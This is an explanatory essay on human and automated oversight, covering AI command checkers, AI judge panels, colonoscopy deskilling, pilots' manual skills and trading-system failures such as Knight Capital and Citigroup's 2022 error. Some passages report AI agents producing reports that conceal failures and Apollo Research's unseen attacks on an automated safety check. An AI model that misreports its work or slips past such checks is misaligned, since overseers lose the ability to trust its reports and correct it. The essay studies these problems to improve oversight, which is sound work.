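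### What an automated checker adds

An automated checker does not tire, and if it is fast enough, it can examine every action before the action takes effect. Its value to an organisation depends more on how many errors it catches that existing safeguards would miss. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so adding them to the check would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

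Those six refusals also suggest that people and the check tended to miss the same commands. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers would have refused about 16 of them if their refusals had been unrelated to the check's mistakes. They refused only six, presumably because some dangerous commands look harmless to anyone. The value of a second reviewer therefore depends on how much the two reviewers' mistakes overlap, as well as on each one's accuracy.

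The overlap matters even more when a checker shares the faults of the system it checks. If a system makes 200 errors and the checker catches 90 percent of every kind, 20 get through. But if half of the errors come from a mistaken assumption that the checker shares, it misses all 100 of those and ten of the others, so 110 get through. Raising its detection rate for the other errors to 99 percent would reduce the total only to 101. A less accurate checker that did not share the assumption would help far more.

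Relying on two copies of the same AI model is an obvious risk, and Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of AI judges give some indirect evidence of this. They told some judges in each panel a true background belief and the others a false one, then had them all discuss a debate. During the discussion, accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. It fell from 51 to 48 percent in panels of seven copies of one model, a change that could be due to chance. In these single-model panels, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to adopt one, while the reverse was true in the mixed panels. The mixed panels also had different personas and started with higher accuracy, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of using different models.

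Checking an AI's work with another company's model is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT models selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 audited samples of 30 papers at each stage. Claude agreed with 90 percent of the initial screening decisions and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues still warn that models from different families may make similar errors, and they call for larger independent audits.

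Giving the checker a different source of information may matter more than using a different model. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can produce reports that conceal failures. If an agent reports that it has paid a supplier, a second AI that reads only the report can be misled just as a person can, but one that looks up the bank balance can find out whether the money left. Where a simple program can compare the report with the balance, it may be a better checker than another AI because it does not interpret anything.

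Detecting an error also achieves little if nobody acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports an analysis of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 percent of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31 percent of all the runs, a problem was flagged but no response removed the error. An AI model classified the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Because the analysis covered only failed runs, it does not show how often agents correct themselves in time. Still, a checker whose warnings go to the agent that made the mistake may need separate authority to stop the work.

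An organisation should test a checker on errors the system has made and on new ones devised by outsiders to find out what the checker adds. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check with examples Anthropic had not seen. After Anthropic strengthened the check against an earlier set of attacks, it caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. An overall detection rate would not have shown these new misses.

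### Trading, credit and grid control

The debate, critique and approval experiments used scientific claims, code, puzzles and everyday computer tasks, not trades, loan files or power grids. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled studies of AI oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, so their figures poorly predict results in any particular workplace. Some of the patterns are more likely than the figures to hold in real workplaces.

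Vaccaro and colleagues' results apply most closely to credit, because most of their evidence comes from tasks like that of a clerk who sees a recommendation and then approves or refuses a loan. If the software predicts repayment better than the clerk does, her routine overrides will probably lower accuracy. But the bank may not know whether she or the software predicts better, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of them, though it would lose some money on bad loans.

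Critique looks most promising for grid plans that engineers review hours in advance. An AI critic could predict which line would overload and under what conditions, and an engineer could test that claim with an ordinary power-flow calculation. This would meet Elasky and colleagues' condition that the judge verifies the objection. Critique would not help the engineer approve adjustments that take effect within a second.

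At a trading firm, the equivalent is the decision to release a new version of the program while the market is closed. A critic might find a fault in the code overnight, but neither critique nor debate gives a person time to approve individual orders the next day. Approval fatigue is more likely among staff who clear alerts that are nearly all false, such as the payments that European banks flagged under asset-freeze rules. Their detection rate could be higher or lower than the 5 percent that Anthropic's testers managed late in a session.

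## Field studies of skill loss and of human overrides

Colonoscopy gives researchers an unusual chance to measure unaided detection at work. An endoscopist passes a camera through a patient's large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the same video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. If a clinic runs the software only on some days, its records show how well the same doctors do without it. A bank would need similar records to learn how many errors its clerks would find with the checker off.

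### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Four Polish centres began using AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021, and it then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

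This detection rate differs from a hit rate, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. If 40 percent of patients had one in both periods, the doctors went from finding 71 percent of the affected patients to finding 56 percent. But the detection rate would have fallen by the same amount if the doctors had kept finding 71 percent while the share of patients with an adenoma fell from 40 to about 32 percent.

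The patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list. The centres' diagnostic examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier workload might have tired or hurried the doctors. Some of the added examinations presumably replaced screening, so the total workload may have grown by less than this increase. The change in the mix of patients is a more serious problem. Adjusted for age group and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the AI was introduced. But 37 percent of patients had no recorded reason for their examination, so Budzyń and colleagues could adjust only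 crudely for why people had come.

Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, compared with the 28.4 percent they had managed alone a few months earlier. This makes lost skill less convincing as the whole explanation, because in randomised trials this kind of software raised detection by about 8 percentage points, which should have more than made up for the loss. The software may have helped little in everyday practice, or something else, such as the mix of patients, may have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors working unaided in them had been using AI on other days and had become worse without it.

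It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. The doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations both before and after the change, but with numbers this small, a moderate decline could easily have gone undetected.

Osmani pointed out that three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to lose a skill. A change of habit seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping them, as if they were waiting for it to mark something. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues called this kind of change "skill reallocation", in which doctors pay less attention to spotting growths and more to tasks such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmless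 as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong, and they recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and could not settle the matter.

### Later colonoscopy studies

If habit caused the fall, doctors should recover once they stop using AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

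| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly from the first period to the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from roughly a five-point fall to a two-point rise, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

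Pedersen and colleagues think both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off. But the experienced Norwegians did no better with the AI than without it, and may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from it, but by the last period they had about 17 months' more experience than in the first, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in that last period.

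*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) casts doubt on the idea that unaided detection falls whenever doctors alternate between working with and without AI. A single centre put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. Pedersen and colleagues note that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which is also a weakness of their own results for inexperienced doctors.

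In a much larger American study, the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at 42 veterans' health facilities that received AI and slipped from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at 97 others, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026). The facilities with AI are better off as long as it is running, but the study did not measure unaided detection separately. An accompanying editorial warned that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the AI was removed. Gan and Gan's model describes the same risk for organisations with very good checkers.

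*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That study is a good reason for hospitals to measure unaided detection, but it is weak evidence that AI destroys the skill. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then compare both groups' unaided performance on similar patients.

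### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airlines have used autopilots for decades, so researchers can look for skills that pilots lose more slowly. In the simulator study mentioned earlier, Casner and colleagues compared different skills in the same pilots. Other researchers have compared pilots with different amounts of practice.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator. They flew an approach by hand with one engine shut down and a crosswind, then climbed away because cloud hid the runway. On average, they had made 25 flights in the previous month but only three approaches by hand. Examiners judged the flying of 22 percent noticeably weak but tolerable. All of them had just passed a licence check.

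Pilots with more recent practice held their speed more steadily and made smaller corrections. Total flying hours predicted performance poorly, and career experience in less automated aircraft made only a moderate difference. If these relationships are causal, an airline cannot rely on early-career experience to keep a senior captain's manual skills sharp.

But pilots have some choice about when to switch off the autopilot. Those who fly well may do it more often because they are confident, so the link between practice and skill may partly reflect the effect of skill on practice. Ebbatson acknowledges that attitudes may affect how much people practise. He also compared experience with dozens of performance measures, so a few of the correlations probably arose by chance.

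Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) partly avoids this problem, because it compared pilots whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. Long-haul pilots may land only a few times a month, however much they like flying by hand. The study tested 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of how accurately they flew an approach by hand, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice was a better predictor than total flying hours or time since flight school.

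An earlier study gives a better idea of how large such a gap can be. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, chose two groups that were as different as possible:

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
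| Average landings in past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed outside the licensing limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The captains had more than four times as much flying experience as the first officers but were almost four times as likely to stray outside the limits. They were also 20 years older and flew a simulated aircraft more than four times as heavy. Their last two simulator sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. Lack of practice is a reasonable explanation, but its effect cannot be separated from the other differences in this study. The later study treated captains and first officers separately within each fleet, but long-haul and short-haul pilots still differ in more than how often they land.

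*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) found that 30 airline pilots, flying without automation, performed basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. The study had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it does not prove that their skills had declined, but it does mean that an airline could not safely assume they were competent because they had once qualified. Haslbeck and colleagues report that pilots in Gillen's research overrated their flying skills, so an airline cannot simply rely on pilots' own assessments either. In Ebbatson's sample, 77 percent thought automation had made their manual flying worse, so pilots may know that their skills have declined without knowing by how much.

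### Practice that nobody counted

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and ordinary flights. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots remained proficient at manual flying. According to Gan and Gan, the agency also could not easily find out how often pilots flew by hand. It therefore had no good way to tell whether airlines had followed its advice or whether the advice had worked.

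Counting landings would not have been enough to tell whether the long-haul captains in the European study were proficient. US rules require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. The captains made 3.4 landings a month, or about ten in 90 days, which is three times this minimum, and a quarter of them still flew outside the limits. To keep its pilots proficient, an airline needs to test them on the manoeuvres they would have to perform without automation, and adjust their practice if they do badly.

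Practice on real flights also carries some risk. Ebbatson describes the crew of an Airbus A321 who chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand in fairly good weather. They forgot to select a setting that would have prompted them to descend, and came in slightly high. The pilot could not steady the aircraft afterwards, and its tail struck the runway. Pilots told Ebbatson that they were in a "catch 22" because they might make a mistake if they switched the automation off, but would lose their skills if they always left it on. A simulator reduces the danger, but may not reproduce everything that makes a real approach difficult.

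Power companies and banks could run the same kind of study on their own staff. A power company could have engineers restore part of a simulated grid by hand, then compare those who had practised last month with those who had not practised for a year. A bank could give old loan files to clerks with different amounts of recent manual work. Both employers should choose at random who gets the practice. The pilots' results suggest that recent practice matters, but they don't show whether bank clerks need to practise every week or every year.

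### When overrides help

People who have a skill may not use it on the right cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and a program gives them a risk score based on county records. A fault made the program miscalculate some inputs, so it showed the wrong score for some families. The researchers could later work out the correct scores and see what the workers had done.

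The workers were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did not need to understand the software to do this, because the fault that damaged the score left their other information intact. They had heard the caller's account, which was not part of the score, and they could look up the family's records themselves. They therefore had a reason to doubt a high score when the complaint was minor and the family's history uneventful.

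The workers may not have known that the program was broken. They may have relied on the call and the records in every case, and a wrong score would conflict with those more often than a correct one. That is still useful protection, but it may not lead anyone to report or repair the fault. The study also cannot show that each override was the right decision for the child, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the worker had decided differently. If the caller had given little detail and the records had been wrong, the workers would have had much less reliable information.

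The effect of overrides can be measured more directly in lending, because lenders can see which borrowers repay. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) ran a randomised field experiment in which some lenders could adjust the output of an AI credit model and others could not. They found that discretion improved lending outcomes. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the lenders with discretion were just better at their jobs. However, an average improvement does not show that every adjustment helped, or that other lenders would do as well.

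Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI usually do worse than the better of the two working alone, but these lenders may have had information about borrowers that the model lacked. Outperforming lenders who have no discretion is also a different test from outperforming the best available model.

A bank could test whether its clerks' overrides help by recording every override they propose and letting a random half take effect. In each disputed case, either the clerk or the software would approve the loan, so the bank would lend in about half of these cases and learn whether those applicants repaid. It could then compare the profits and losses from following the clerks with those from following the software. The test would not cover applicants whom both had refused, and the bank would have to check that deciding disputed cases at random was lawful and fair to the applicants.

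### Work nobody has done by hand

All of these people were doing tasks within manual capacity. Doctors found adenomas before they had AI, and pilots landed aircraft before autopilots could. Researchers can therefore compare people who use the automation with people who worked before it existed or who still do the work by hand. They can't make this comparison for Knight's order router, because its supervisors never had the skill to do its work manually.

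Among endoscopists, trainees who have always had AI are the closest case to people who supervise a process too large to do by hand. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists, some trained with AI and some conventionally, and concluded that training with AI improved the quality of later colonoscopies. With only six people, a couple of talented trainees could account for the difference. Even these trainees could be compared with doctors who had learned without AI, whereas people who supervise an order router or a large power-grid program have no manual standard for the whole task.

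Supervisors can still lose the skills of noticing a fault, stopping the program and repairing the damage. Drills on a copy of the system could test these skills, as long as some of the drills contain no fault. Otherwise a supervisor who stopped the program at every odd reading would get a perfect score. Nuclear regulators already require something similar. Gan and Gan note that US reactor operators take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified abnormal events.

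Such drills would produce only rough figures. If ten supervisors each did four drills a year and succeeded in 80 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, even if every drill counted as a separate test. The firm could not tell whether a fall from 80 to 70 percent the next year was real or due to chance. It could learn more from the failures, for example if three supervisors all looked at the wrong screen.

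Judging whether an override was correct is harder when nobody can work out the right answer by hand. For example, an engineer might reject a grid program's plan because she thinks it will overload a line. The company can run the rejected plan in a simulator to check for an overload. But if the simulator and the program use the same outdated limit for the line, the simulator will show that the plan was safe. The company would count her override as a mistake, even though she had noticed an error that both programs shared. To judge her fairly, the company needs an independent source for the line's limit, such as a recent inspection.

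The caller was such a source for the child-welfare workers. A trading supervisor could use the record of customers' orders in the same way, if she received it in time to act.

Practice might matter for diagnosis and repair as it does for flying, though the studies of pilots did not test that. Diagnosis and repair can also get worse without anyone forgetting anything, because engineers who know the system leave and the knowledge of those who stay may predate recent updates. To detect this, a firm would have to test whoever is currently on duty, using the current software, because testing the same people on the same old fault every year would miss it.

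## Failures in finance: what people noticed, stopped and repaired

Real failures show how people handle faults that nobody thought to include in a drill. Financial regulators investigate the largest ones closely enough to time some events to the second. In the four failures described here, people had their best opportunities to intervene before the system failed, but mostly missed them. In one case a person stopped the damage while it was happening, and people were also useful in cleaning up afterwards.

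### A $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The order form had one box for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the morning's events.

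A person could easily tell $444 billion from $58 million without understanding the trading software. But an outside price feed had failed that morning, so the software used −1 in place of the index price. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000 in the field where the trader looked for the order's value. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader checked only this one. The operators at Three Mile Island had made a similar mistake when they used one reading to infer another.

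At 8:56, a box appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Reading them all at five seconds each would have taken about an hour. Sixty-five of the warnings were "hard" blocks, which no trader could override, and the rest were "soft" blocks, which a trader could dismiss. The most useful soft warning, about the order's total value, was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because the price feed was down. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings without scrolling. A final box then showed the number of remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

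The long list was a poor test of attention. According to the PRA, a trader explained after a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020 that the warning box came up frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Traders were therefore used to closing it, much as the testers were used to approving one command after another for a coding agent. Habit is a weaker excuse for missing the error in the final box, which contained two figures, one of them more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended.

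Automatic controls removed most of the order before or during trading:

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| They began to trade, then automatic controls suspended them | 242 | $163bn |
| They remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

By the time the trader cancelled what was left, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was 0.3 percent of the order as entered but 24 times the intended sale. It would presumably have sold more without the automatic controls, and the trading algorithm's schedule also helped. The algorithm cut each order into small pieces and spread them over the rest of the day in line with the usual volume of trading. Traders use this method to get close to the average market price. That morning it also kept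 sales to about $100 million of shares a minute, which is slow for a $189 billion order and gave someone time to notice the error.

### The people whose job was to watch

The team that normally monitored such orders was on scheduled leave. At 8:48, eight minutes before the order went through, it handed monitoring over to a desk that mainly looked after outside clients. That desk received 284 alerts within six seconds of the start of trading, one for each order above $25 million. The monitoring screen showed that they all came from a single trader, but the desk did not pass them on.

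European share prices then dropped. One regional index, which excludes the UK, fell just over 4 percent in five minutes. Staff on the covering desk phoned other trading desks in the firm, read the newswires to find out why, and answered clients' questions about the fall. They did not at first connect the fall with the alerts on their own system, and learned of the firm's involvement from a senior manager after the trader had cancelled the order.

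A second team watched for signs of disorderly markets. The PRA found that the team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, leaving eight for the team to see. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake by chance at 9:07, while checking that a junior colleague had booked a placeholder for the client's trade. The firm's risk system showed an $800 million position that would gain if shares fell, concentrated in European shares and growing rapidly. It should have shown a position of just over $1 billion that would gain if shares rose. The trader went back to the order screen, saw the error, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. At the average pace of selling, about $350 million of the $1.4 billion was sold in those three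 and a half minutes.

The trader could not have judged thousands of small sales across 13 countries, but could spot the error from one total in a separate system that the failed price feed had not affected. An easy check like this can work even when the task itself is far beyond manual capacity. But this one worked only because the trader happened to look at the colleague's booking. If the trader had looked ten minutes later, the firm might have sold another $1 billion.

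Cancelling the order stopped further sales but did not undo the earlier ones, and the incident cost Citigroup $48 million. Within two weeks the firm added a $4 billion hard limit on whole baskets. The limit would have stopped this order, but not an order ten times the intended size.

### A fault that Knight's staff could see but not place

The Citigroup trader recognised the mistake as soon as the risk system gave them a reason to look for one. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's staff also saw within minutes that something was wrong, but they did not know what.

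The fault in Knight's router was years old. It involved a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares bought or sold for a customer and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched it on again, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

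In July 2012, Knight installed new code for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the switch that had once activated an older function, Power Peg, which was safe as long as the Power Peg code had been removed from every server. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

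From 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system sent staff automatic emails that referred to the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". According to the SEC, it had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Fixing the error before then would have cost almost nothing, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Staff did not use the emails to diagnose the problem later that morning either.

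When the market opened, seven servers worked properly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from elsewhere, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

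Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. If those positions had grown at a steady rate for 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in the first second. A person watching a better screen might have reacted in a minute or two, but by then the total would have been in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Only an automatic limit could have worked as intended. Knight had one for some strategies of one trading group but none for the router.

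The technology team looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a sensible first guess, since the system had failed on the day of the update. But those servers still held Power Peg, so more customer orders activated it and the problem grew.

The team could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause of the fault, which they needed only for the repair. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router would also have interrupted customers' genuine orders, so staff who expected to find the fault within five minutes might reasonably have hesitated. The final loss of more than $460 million works out to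 an average of about $10 million a minute.

Knight's trading also meant that some other investors got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume, and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

### Stopping first and diagnosing later

Citigroup also had a runaway router in May 2021, but the PRA describes a different response. The firm was sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for one stock. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and a Citigroup IT team got approval to cancel the client order that had generated all the others. The orders had stopped by 14:45, after the firm had sent 1,066,493. Sending that many at 600 a second takes about half an hour, so the fault had probably been running for about 12 minutes when the exchange noticed it.

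The IT team could act before it knew the cause, which Citigroup found afterwards and corrected within two days. Four months earlier, staff had asked for some duplicate checks to be switched off, and a software bug meant that this also disabled the control that should have caught repeated orders. Citigroup's monitoring detected nothing unusual because its alert came from the disabled control. The exchange detected the problem because it was counting the orders it received.

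Someone who understands only part of a problem can also do harm by fixing that part. In May 2018, a client wanted to move its shares from another bank to Citigroup, so the firm had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price. The two orders would have cancelled out, but the exchange rejected both because they were too big. The desk that handled rejections saw only the purchase. It split the purchase in two and sent one part, for 2 million shares, before the closing auction ended, with no limit on the price and no matching sale. This pushed up the closing price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

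That desk did its job competently with the information it had. Its software did not link the two orders or put the largest alerts first, and the trader had not told the desk about the plan. Knight's technicians likewise corrected what they thought was the fault, in the part of the system they suspected. The successful interventions at Citigroup in 2021 and 2022 both halted everything that came from one source. Those two may also have been easier, since staff could cancel a single order, and four interventions are too few to establish a rule. But they fit Bainbridge's view that operators who can safely shut a process down should not have to diagnose it first.

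### Five seconds in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) presents their findings.

At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The investor used an algorithm set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished. It would sell about 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded, and about 4,500 after one in which 50,000 were.

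This rule works well when high volume means many people want to buy, but badly when traders are passing the same contracts around, because each resale adds to the volume and makes the algorithm sell faster. A person selling by hand would probably have slowed down as the price dropped. The investor could have built the same caution into the algorithm before 2:32.

By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, almost half of the total, according to FOW's trade-press article *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Investors who were not trading back and forth had sold about 80,000 contracts net, while similar investors had bought about 50,000. That left about 30,000 for others to hold, and short-term traders had little reason to keep them as the price fell. Buyers were also withdrawing from a large fund that tracks the same index, and standing orders to buy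 its shares had dropped to about 600,000, a quarter of the morning's level. In four and a half minutes, the E-mini fell 5 percent and the fund 6 percent.

At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago exchange CME paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned, and the price stabilised.

Anyone with a price screen could see the fall, but not its cause. A 5 percent drop caused by a badly designed selling program looks much like one caused by terrible news that has not yet reached the newswires. Citigroup's covering desk had the same difficulty in 2022, even though the explanation was on another screen. The five-second pause was too short for a person to investigate anything, but it could help without a diagnosis because it gave buyers, many of them also programs, time to return.

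It is hard to know how much the pause contributed to the recovery. Prices might have fallen far enough to attract buyers anyway, and there is no comparable episode without a pause to check against. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the advisory committee that the two regulators set up thought the pause had worked well that day, but that five seconds might be too short after a major news event. That seems right, because after real news investors have to work out what their shares are worth, and some will want to do that themselves.

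### Which trades to undo

The pause applied to the E-mini and did not undo the bad trades already made in individual shares. After the market closed, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, agreed to cancel trades at prices more than 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Many trades at less extreme but still poor prices stood.

A 60 percent threshold is manageable because officials can apply it to any number of trades without judging each one, but it treats similar sellers very differently. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back because the price was 62.5 percent too low, while someone who had sold it for $17 did not, because that price was only 57.5 percent too low.

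Cancelling trades can also create new losses. Suppose a third investor bought that share for $15 and resold it for $38 a few minutes later. The exchange cancels the purchase but lets the sale stand, since $38 is close to the earlier price. The investor now owes a share and may have to pay $40 for it, turning an apparent $23 profit into a $2 loss. A lower threshold would help more of the original sellers but put more people in this position. This is a reason to cancel only the most extreme trades, and to do it quickly, before people make further trades that depend on them.

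People are suited to this work because it requires judgement about fairness, the trades have already happened, and a few hours' delay is tolerable. But the people who did it could not restore the market that would have existed without the crash, and instead chose which losses to let stand.

### A payment system that stopped

T2, the European Central Bank's system for large euro payments between banks, stopped working on 27 February 2025 and stayed down for much of the day, whereas the systems in the other cases did too much. Staff misdiagnosed the fault at first, which delayed the switch to a backup system. Meanwhile, contingency processing could handle only the most urgent payments.

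Stopping the process could not help because it had already stopped, and the harm came from payments not being made. Staff had to find the fault or move the work elsewhere. They had hours, far longer than Knight's technicians, but diagnosis still delayed the recovery. Time pressure alone therefore does not explain why people struggle during a failure. Even without losses of $10 million a minute, people can misread a complicated system while repairing it.

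Staff usually have good reason to want a diagnosis before switching to a backup. A second site can replace a broken machine, but it may have copied any fault in the records, so switching without knowing the cause could leave staff with two damaged systems. Meanwhile, every hour spent looking for the cause adds to the backlog. An organisation can make this choice easier by setting a time after which staff switch even without a diagnosis, provided it has checked in advance that switching would not make a data fault worse.

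The contingency processing was a manual fallback that could do only part of T2's work. Even a small fallback can prevent much of the serious harm if staff can identify the urgent payments, but it doesn't help people whose salaries are among the rest.

### How much people helped before, during and after

Before each of the trading failures, people had time to prevent it with fairly simple work that didn't require trading at a computer's speed. At Knight, a second technician could have compared the code on eight servers, a check that the SEC thought could have averted the whole event. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the value of whole baskets since 2013, and somebody only had to copy it to London. The investor in the flash crash could have set its algorithm to slow down when the price fell.

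In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that managers were not monitoring traders' overrides of soft blocks, including in the order system that the trader used in 2022. They warned that this could lead to mistaken orders, which might disrupt the market. The firm fixed a large majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff raised in those years, according to the PRA, but the warning box was still easy to dismiss 21 months after the auditors' report.

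People also introduced several of the faults during these quiet periods. Knight's engineers moved a counter and did not retest the code. In March 2020, Citigroup staff raised the price movement needed to suspend an order from 5 to 15 percent because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change for two years. The old setting would have suspended more of the mistaken order in 2022. People therefore have the most influence before a failure, but that influence is not always useful.

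People's record during the failures is mixed. Knight's technicians made things worse, and two monitoring teams at Citigroup contributed nothing. The trader there stopped the largest potential loss, when up to $24.6 billion of orders could still have been executed. The trader had an independent total to look at, one order to cancel and an algorithm that spread its trades over a whole day. If any one of these had been missing, the outcome would probably have been closer to Knight's. A firm that wants people to be able to intervene can provide all three in advance.

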